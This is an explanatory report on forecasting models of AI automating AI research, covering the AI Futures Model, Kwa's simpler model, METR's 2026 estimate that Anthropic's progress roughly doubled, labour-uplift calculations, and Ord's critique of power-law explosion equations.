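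Faster coding also has limited value without enough chips. In the model, coding labour and computing power combine to produce experiments, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.87, just inside the range Davidson had inferred for AI research. Lifland's 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times, so the model allows for anything from a severe bottleneck to almost none.

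The second stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches the best humans'. By default, the model assumes that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. AI replaces the researchers it is better than, starting with the weakest, so its effect is small at first and grows quickly once it overtakes the rest.

In the last stage, AI does all the research, which creates a feedback loop. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments, and it improves software according to Jones's equation. Better software raises effective compute, which improves taste. This stage leads to superintelligence, defined as AI whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional.

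METR's trend helps determine when the last two stages begin, but has little effect on how fast they go. An early user seemed to find an exception. In the model, going from automated coder to superintelligence took 2.7 years if each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last, but more than four years if all doublings took equally long. The second takeoff was slower mostly because the automated coder arrived later, when the company's computing power was growing more slowly. Delaying the coder by changing a different parameter gave the same takeoff.

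### When better taste is enough

The model's authors call its fastest form of takeoff a taste-only singularity. In this case, progress accelerates even though the company adds no chips and gets no better at coding. Let A be software efficiency, and let m be the number of times taste doubles when efficiency doubles once. With coding and chips fixed, research effort is proportional to A^m, and Jones's equation becomes:

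dA/dt = k A^(1+m−β)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + m − β, and progress accelerates if m is greater than β. This is the same condition as before, except that the researchers get better instead of growing in number.

With Lifland's median m of 0.248, doubling efficiency improves taste by 19%. With the median β of 0.315, however, the next doubling of efficiency takes 24% more research effort. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 5% longer than the last, so in the median case better taste alone is not enough to make successive doublings faster. Taste doubles after about four doublings of efficiency, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last.

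The condition holds in 38% of Lifland's simulations. In 17%, progress accelerates at least as sharply as it did with *AI 2027*'s median settings. The 62% where the condition fails aren't all slow, because the company's computing power keeps growing during takeoff and AI keeps getting better at coding. The median simulation goes from automated coder to superintelligence in about five years.

Like Tadepalli's 49%, the 38% reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs. The value of m depends on how much better top researchers are than median ones and on how quickly AI improves at research taste. For the first, Lifland and his colleagues had a survey of 12 people. They estimated the second from how fast AI had passed through the range of human ability in other skills, so they used the human range as a unit of taste. The model uses more data about coding than about taste, but taste largely determines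 the speed of takeoff.

Kokotajlo acknowledged this imbalance and trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its date forecasts. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about any parameter's value.

### How far the forecasters trusted their model

The AI Futures Model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the models for *AI 2027* had. With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group divided the five years as follows:

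| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |
| AI helps research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| The company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |

Most of this delay came from changing the equations, and only a small part came from new data. The old timelines model implicitly assumed that software doesn't get harder to improve, so if AI permanently doubled researchers' productivity, software would permanently improve at twice the percentage rate. The group also found a bug in how the old model calculated AI's contribution between the present and the superhuman coder. The group deserves credit for finding and publishing these mistakes, but readers of the original forecast could not have seen a five-year error in its reported uncertainty.

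Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the new model's results to make their own forecasts. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, which Lifland moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo moved the median from 2029 to 2030.

They adjusted the takeoff results in the other direction. The model gave a 43% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under three years, and Lifland raised this to 60%. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy, as well as companies' ability to switch to research that needs fewer chips. These are sensible reasons to adjust the forecast, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement, so the 60% figure depends about as much on Lifland as on the model.

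Kokotajlo also tried different shapes for the trend. With exponential instead of superexponential growth in horizons, the forecast for the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. With exponential growth at the faster pace of recent models, which doubled about every four months, the forecast was 2030. An observer in 2025 therefore needed to know whether the recent speed-up was the start of superexponential growth, a lasting shift to faster exponential growth, or a temporary burst.

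Kokotajlo leaned towards a temporary burst, because scores on other benchmarks had also sped up and nobody expected those to be superexponential. AI companies had also begun in 2024 to spend far more on reinforcement learning. They could expand it very quickly while it was a small part of their training, but not once it made up most of it. The doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported almost a year later is evidence against a slowdown by then, though it doesn't distinguish a lasting change of pace from superexponential growth.

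The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In the group's first revision of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was METR's new set of tasks, which had shortened the measured doubling time, partly by lowering older models' scores.

By August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, compared with a median of 2031 the previous December. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole group moved this milestone to 2027 in November, mainly because of new evidence on how much AI was already speeding up research.

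### What remains with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, thought the AI Futures Model was too sensitive to time horizons. A single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last, could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted anyone could estimate this parameter well, because it isn't clear what a very long horizon means. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, while METR's tasks are all self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or with none.

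METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa wrote in February 2026, leaves out time horizons altogether. It has eight parameters and two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(CS))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly further progress automates the rest.

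The second equation shows where the date comes from. Suppose AI can do 35% of research tasks at the start of 2026. For AI to reach 99%, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks has to rise about 184-fold. Kwa assumed that software was improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If these rates held, AI would reach 99% after about three years with his most optimistic value of v, and after eight and a half with his most pessimistic. In the simulations, computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and software gets harder to improve. Their median date is in the second half of 2032.

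Kwa made several assumptions that slow progress in the model. AI never takes over every task, automated tasks can't make up for human ones, and research taste isn't a separate skill that could become superhuman. Progress also can't become superexponential unless its inputs do. In most simulations, research output still reaches between 300 and 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

Automation contributes less to this increase than growth in computing power does. At 99% automation, the labour available for each remaining task has increased a hundredfold, but with α at 0.2, a typical value in Kwa's range, this multiplies research output by only 2.5.

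Kwa concluded that the findings of the AI Futures Model are fairly robust to simplification, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. The first conclusion is useful because it means a date in the early 2030s didn't require an infinite time horizon or superhuman taste. The second is too strong, because Kwa took the inputs from educated guesses, other forecasters' models and conversations with people in the field. Agreement between models that share so many inputs is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

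A forecast that leaves out time horizons must still convert benchmark progress into automated work. The conversion now depends on a guessed value for v, which, along with β, has the largest effect on the date. Raising automation from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold gain in effective compute at one end of Kwa's range for v and a 67-fold gain at the other.

Kwa suggests estimating these values from repeated experiments on how much AI speeds up researchers, or from records of which tasks companies automate each year. Testing the model against the past probably isn't feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

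## Is AI already accelerating AI research, and did the models foresee it?

By late 2026, AI was doing enough AI research for people to compare the forecasts with events. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

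Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a METR study that occupied about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly to analyse the data.

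Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, so readers have to take much of the case on trust. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

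### What METR measured and what it judged

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Finding | Figure | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AECI scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Measurement, 95% interval 1.5–2.8 |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times | Measurement |
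| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times | Measurement |
| Progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times the earlier rate | Judgement; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Guess |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies to only one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

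METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with other developers is misleading.

Outsiders also can't reproduce the result from released models. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. That pattern no longer fits when the unreleased models are included. Adding the latest ones raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier published figure of about 1.7 to 1.9.

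The 80% is the weakest number in the table because METR's reasons for it are redacted. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't account for the change.

The guess also covers only the present. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an earlier statement by Anthropic about Mythos Preview, in which the company interviewed the people who had done the work and credited the gains it could identify to human research. So people may have started the acceleration, and AI may now be sustaining it.

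### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more. By then she worked at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. The quantity she wanted was the labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Her estimate has three steps:

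1. Capability depends on effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must supply all the extra growth. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She widens this to 2 to 3, since the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
2. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally in the search for better algorithms, and that σ is 1. The labour uplift is then the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9.
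3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and chip purchases used to offset this, but they aren't growing any faster now, so the uplift has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, it may have reached about 10.

The first step also assumes that a point on Anthropic's index always represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. With that assumption, the range of 2.5 to 3 follows if algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

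The second step is less certain. Ho and Whitfill put the weight on labour at about a third instead of a half, which means cubing instead of squaring and gives a range of 8 to 27. With equal weights but a σ of 0.71, as in one column of Davidson's table of compute bottlenecks, the range is about 5 to 22. The more severely compute limits research, the larger the labour uplift must be to explain the same doubling. A sceptic who believes in severe bottlenecks must therefore either accept a very large uplift or doubt METR's finding.

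The third step depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year and have improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. The necessary uplift rises from about 6 to about 10 if each doubling takes 24% more research than the last, as in Lifland's median settings for the AI Futures Model, and to more than 30 if each doubling takes twice as much as the last. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

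Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed by hiring any number of people.

### What the staff reported

Cotra's figure is close to what Anthropic's staff informally report, an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. But people can judge their own speed poorly, which makes the agreement less impressive. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though unlike Anthropic's staff, they had little experience with AI tools.

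In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for basic details, such as the wording of the question and how long people had spent on their answers.

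METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and criticised the survey's small sample and framing, among other things. METR still runs its own surveys and regards them as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because people answer complicated quantitative questions badly but some questions are very hard to study any other way (METR, 2026).

### What eight times as much code implies

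Records of merged code don't rely on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as before coding agents arrived. In July, Kwa used this figure to estimate the labour uplift.

He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI didn't help with the other half. If σ between coding and other work is 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. It changes surprisingly little for other values of σ:

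| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, extra code adds little without more of the other work, so researchers move their time elsewhere. Code output can then rise eightfold only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time. When σ is high, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller gain in coding speed can explain the same output. The two effects nearly cancel for an eightfold increase, but they would cancel less closely for a fiftyfold one.

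The estimate is more sensitive to the value of the code. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job. Using METR's 2025 experiment, Kwa roughly estimated that it writes 1.83 times as many, which leaves a real increase in code of about 4.4 times. After also allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, he got an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also be producing code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, or coding more because it has become fun. But even a 1.3-fold gain in the rest of their work would raise the basic estimate from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and noted that others at METR disagreed.

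Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is well below the staff's March estimate of 4. If staff exaggerated by the same proportion in the autumn, their 12 would become 7.5, which is still within the range of 4 to 9 from Cotra's second step. This check is rough, since Kwa left out help with tasks other than coding, but it suggests that the uplift would be large even if staff exaggerated it.

Kwa also converted his result into a speed-up for research as a whole, using a weight on labour of 0.55 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had suggested. With that weight, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its speed. Cotra estimates that a doubling takes more labour, mainly because she counts training compute separately, as a part of progress that AI researchers don't speed up.

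### How far the forecasts missed

Lifland and colleagues used METR's finding to test the AI Futures Model, their simulation of a leading company automating its coding and then its research. They took METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. This matches the public numbers, since 80% of the measured increase of 0.9 is about 0.7.

They had published forecasts from the model less than three months earlier. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Greenblatt, who wasn't using that model, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

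In April, Anthropic described AI's acceleration of its research as well short of a doubling. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up but still put it below a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in that version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

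The model's miss is smaller if METR's lower measurement is right. With a total acceleration of 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range. So the model failed a test against a figure that was partly a guess. However, METR had seen far more evidence than the index, and still judged that the pace had roughly doubled. The model was probably too slow, but the evidence for this is weaker than the 4% figure suggests.

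Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up puts events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The newer model fixed real mistakes in the old equations and moved the dates back by several years, but on this one quantity the old scenario was closer. This doesn't vindicate the old equations, since a faulty model can be right by luck, but it shows that fixing known errors in a model doesn't always improve its next prediction.

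### Filtering the simulations

To update their forecast, Lifland and colleagues first left the model unchanged and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, with AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In these simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. In the typical one, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

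They then added a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May. This moved the dates later, because in most simulations that meet the first condition, the speed-up rises faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

Filtering is the right response if the equations are sound and only the parameter values were off. If the equations are wrong, the surviving simulations may match the new figure only because extreme parameter values make up for what the model lacks. Since these runs were rare even under Kokotajlo's settings, the date of February 2027 deserves little weight by itself.

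The group also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

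The first method is the most informative because it doesn't depend on further acceleration. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, it reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. The date therefore depends less on an intelligence explosion than the group's headline suggests. But the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence for that date than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company over the same few months.

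All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They couldn't determine why their model had been wrong. They considered different parameter values and different equations, and they suspect that one of the main problems may be how the model handles coding shortly before the automated coder, the point at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. If AI that is nearly at that level already helps far more than the model assumes, the model would miss the early part of the acceleration even if it describes the later stages well.

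### The case for a weaker loop

In September, before METR's report came out, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) published *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, a detailed sceptical argument. He accepted that AI already helps to improve AI, but argued that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In his view, real research is harder than benchmarks, and large gains in measured performance bring sharply diminishing returns. He also argued that keeping up the same pace already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI might be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

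Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's finding weakens that part of his case, at least for one company, but it doesn't refute the rest. AI could double the speed of research without starting a self-sustaining loop, if the remaining ideas got harder and AI's help was only enough to maintain the doubled speed.

The change over time is harder for Naam to explain. If AI's contribution grew from a speed-up of 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the effect is getting stronger quickly. Some of that growth could come from the extra chips Anthropic bought to run its AI researchers, which wouldn't count as AI improving itself. Naam also estimates a much wider gap than others do. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies that the loop needed to be only about 1.6 times stronger. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong and said the field needs better data.

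### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Patel (2026), by contrast, shortened his timeline in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible.

Some of his evidence comes from the companies. In August, Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Both figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they make progress, since researchers could spend seven times as much on agents and get only slightly more done.

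Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord had objected that there is little evidence of AI asking deep questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs this less. Mathematicians value theorems largely for the understanding they bring, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. A system that could keep combining known ideas and testing the results would be very useful to it.

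He gives the transformer as an example. Researchers had the main ingredients before 2017, and an AI researcher he knows, Sholto Douglas, thinks somebody could have put them together two years earlier. A machine with knowledge of every neighbouring field might find many such combinations.

The analogy with mathematics fits the work of finding ideas well, but testing them less well. A computer can check a proof cheaply, but testing whether a training method works at the largest scale may require a very expensive training run. The recent history of mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI research can go with a limited stock of chips.

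In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs. That would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature.

Anthropic's tests fit both views so far. In one, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

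To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path and compared the person's choice with what a model would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The 64% doesn't mean that AI has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. The rise of 13 points in five months is more informative, because the selection was the same for both models.

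METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This finding bears directly on whether chips or human judgement will hold research back, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

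## What do the equations assume without saying so?

Lifland and colleagues could not tell whether their model had underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic because of its parameter values or its equations. Modellers usually give a range for each uncertain parameter, so readers can see how much the result depends on it, but they rarely show results for alternative equations. The form of the equation determines whether growth can reach infinity, and changing it while keeping the same inputs can more than double the progress a model predicts for a single year.

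### Why a power law turns every acceleration into an explosion

Models built on Jones's equation assume that the speed of progress is proportional to a power of the level already reached, as in dA/dt = kA^p. Growth in this form is exponential or slower if p is at most 1, and reaches infinity in a finite time if p is greater than 1. A modeller who uses this equation and finds a rising percentage growth rate therefore has to conclude that the level will reach infinity in a finite time.

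Ord shows that this conclusion comes from the power law and not from the acceleration. He replaces the power with an arbitrary function, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the whole climb from the starting level A₀ takes:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) is always positive, A reaches infinity at time t* when this integral is finite, but never reaches infinity when the integral is infinite, however steep the curve becomes.

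Ord's main example is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is superexponential. But A never becomes infinite in finite time, because the integral of dA/(A log A) has no limit. The table compares this equation, starting from A = 2, with a power law whose exponent is 1.39, the value Li and colleagues use. Both have the same first doubling time.

| Time taken by | A log A | A^1.39 |
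|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Second doubling | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| First 10 doublings together | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| First 100 doublings together | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| All doublings together | Unlimited | 2.9 |

Someone watching capability rise a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, would see it happen sooner under the equation that never reaches infinity than under the one that reaches it at a finite date.

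The logarithm in A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others' discoveries spread. Ord admits that few equations give growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Squaring the logarithm makes growth reach infinity again, and if ideas get harder to find, growth could easily be exponential or slower. So A log A is a weak candidate for a forecast, but it shows that accelerating growth doesn't have to reach infinity in finite time.

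Ord also gives a simpler case, in which some measure of intelligence, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, A follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A is about 1,300 times its starting value after one year and three trillion times after two, but it remains finite on every date.

### How long does one generation take?

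The equations also assume instant feedback. As soon as AI researchers find a better algorithm, all of them are working with it. In practice, a company has to test the algorithm, often train a new model with it, and deploy that model. Ord calls the time each loop takes the "generation time". He compares the loop to a microphone in front of a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps.

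Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and the first takes six months to produce. What follows depends on how long the later generations take:

| Generation time | Capability after 1 year | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | 4 times the start | Doubles every 6 months |
| Halves each round | Infinite | – |
| Halves each round, but never below 1 month | 16 times the start | Doubles every month |

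In the second row, the generations take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 12 months. In the third row, the halving stops after three generations. Growth is superexponential until then and exponential afterwards, at six times the initial rate. Even with this floor on the generation time, capability rises about 4,000-fold a year.

If every generation takes six months, capability can grow extremely fast but can't become infinite by any date, even if the gains per generation keep increasing. Only a finite number of generations fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount. If generation times shrink quickly enough, even a small fixed gain per generation is enough for capability to become infinite in a finite time. A falling doubling time is therefore poor evidence that this will happen, since the doubling time can shrink towards zero because each generation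 brings a bigger improvement, while the generations themselves take as long as ever.

Li and colleagues added a delay to the equation they had borrowed from Chan and colleagues, so that the research workforce at any moment depends on the software of some months earlier. With any fixed delay, however short, capability stays finite at every date, whatever the value of r, the returns to software research. With a delay of three months and r at 1.386, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system at a thousand times its starting level would reach a million times that starting level about half a year later, and a trillion times about half a year after that.

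In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reaches the opposite result, arguing that retraining only delays the acceleration. Suppose software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. To keep training from holding up progress, developers must also halve the length of their training runs, which they can do by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. Software then has to double six times, and the equation's solution takes about 19% longer to reach infinity.

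Davidson gets 19% by assuming that training runs have been getting shorter all along. In a second calculation, a company suddenly automates its research with an AI that took 100 days to train, and retraining extends the time to infinity from about 5 months to about 16. If the first training run took 30 days, retraining doubles the time instead of tripling it.

Davidson's calculation reaches infinity and Li and colleagues' doesn't because Davidson lets training runs become as short as necessary. Under the six-doubling rule, a 100-day run shrinks to 30 days once software has improved about 1,400-fold, and to one day once it has improved about a trillion-fold. This kind of acceleration ends early if nobody can train a leading model in less than a month, but it could last for nearly the whole explosion if a day is enough. Neither calculation includes an estimate of the shortest possible run.

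Some improvements need no retraining, such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model. The proof by Li and colleagues doesn't apply if part of the feedback is instant in this way. Ord expects these quick feedback loops to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same, and he thinks it very unlikely that the slower loops, which require retraining, can become arbitrarily short. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, so that forecasters don't have to assume them.

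### Exponents far outside the data

An exponent fitted to one period of progress may not hold for the next. The computer vision estimate, the starting point for many forecasts, covers ten years in which efficiency doubled every nine months, or about 13 times, for a ten-thousandfold gain. Davidson and Houlden consider further gains by a factor of between a million and ten million billion. The estimate also uses one average growth rate for the whole period, so it could not show whether the exponent changed during those ten years.

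A small drift in the exponent p would greatly change the result. Suppose p starts at 1.39 and falls by 0.05 each time capability doubles. It drops below 1 after eight doublings, when capability has risen 256-fold. The percentage growth rate peaks at about 3.3 times its initial value and then declines, so capability never becomes infinite. With a constant p, the growth rate after eight doublings would be nearly nine times its initial value and still rising, and capability would become infinite at 16.65 months. No record of AI research is precise enough to rule out a drift of 0.05, since even the average value of r is uncertain by a factor of almost three.

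Li and colleagues list the assumption of a constant exponent as a limitation of their paper, and note that physical limits must eventually bring the exponent below the threshold. It could also rise for a time if AI opened up a new line of research with many easy discoveries.

The AI Futures Model makes a similar extrapolation for research taste. In the model, top researchers are about three standard deviations above the median and get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. The model multiplies by 3.7 again for every further three standard deviations, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much value. That may be right, but no human researcher has been that far above the median, and the survey behind the 3.7 can't show what would happen there.

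### Where does the growth stop?

The simplest equations have no upper limit, and in the others the modellers have to guess where the limit is. Ord distinguishes several kinds of ceiling, which could lie at very different heights. For example, the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible algorithm, or the training data might lack knowledge that people never put into words. An explosion could therefore stop well below the limits of intelligence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes a final stage that levels off at "the limits of intelligence", leaving out these lower ceilings.

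Davidson and Houlden show most clearly how a modeller arrives at a ceiling. To estimate how far software could go beyond the efficiency of human learning, they list seven ways to improve on the brain. For example, learning from more data might help by a factor of 10 to 100,000, better data by 3 to 300, and escaping the brain's physical constraints by 3 to 100. Multiplying all seven gives about 4 orders of magnitude at the low end and about 14 at the high end. They thought 14 seemed extremely high and worried about counting some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10, which reduced the top of the range by a factor of 10,000.

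They also had to choose how progress slows as software approaches its limit. They assumed a steady fall in r, but warn that this could be badly wrong in either direction, because returns might collapse much earlier or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

The difference is large even with all their inputs at the median: an initial eightfold speed-up, a starting r of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 years' worth of progress away. Under their rule, software delivers a little over four years of ordinary AI progress in the first year. If r instead stayed at 1.2 until only one year's worth remained, software would deliver ten years of progress in just over ten months. The two cases differ only in how r changes on the way to the ceiling, and there are no data on that.

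### What a simulated percentage means

In 57% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, software alone compresses three years of AI progress into one. To get this number, they chose a range for each of four inputs, drew a value from each range at random, solved the equations, and repeated this many times. The 57% is a probability that this compression will happen only for someone who accepts the equations, the ranges, the distributions within the ranges, and the way the draws are combined.

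Running more simulations reduces sampling error but not the uncertainty about the assumed ranges. With 200,000 runs, random sampling moves a result like Tadepalli's 49% by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The 57% share also leaves out the chance that the equations are wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that Davidson and Houlden's equations are roughly right, and a 20% chance of such a compression if they are not. That reader's probability of a compression should be 0.7 × 57% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 46%. Lifland made this kind of correction by hand. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and Lifland raised it to 30%.

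Davidson and Houlden also assume that their inputs are independent. They draw the initial speed-up separately from the returns to research, r, but both depend on how much research needs computing power. In the simple equation they use to check the speed-up, giving labour a weight of one half makes progress 15 times as fast. Lowering the weight to a quarter reduces this to about four times, and also halves r if ideas get harder to find at the same rate. Their simulation can still combine a 32-fold speed-up with a severe shortage of compute.

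Suppose an extreme outcome requires both the speed-up and the returns to be in the top third of their ranges. This happens in one run out of nine if the two are drawn independently, but in one out of three if they always rise and fall together. The same is true at the bottom of the ranges, so independent draws probably understate the chance of both an explosion and a fizzle.

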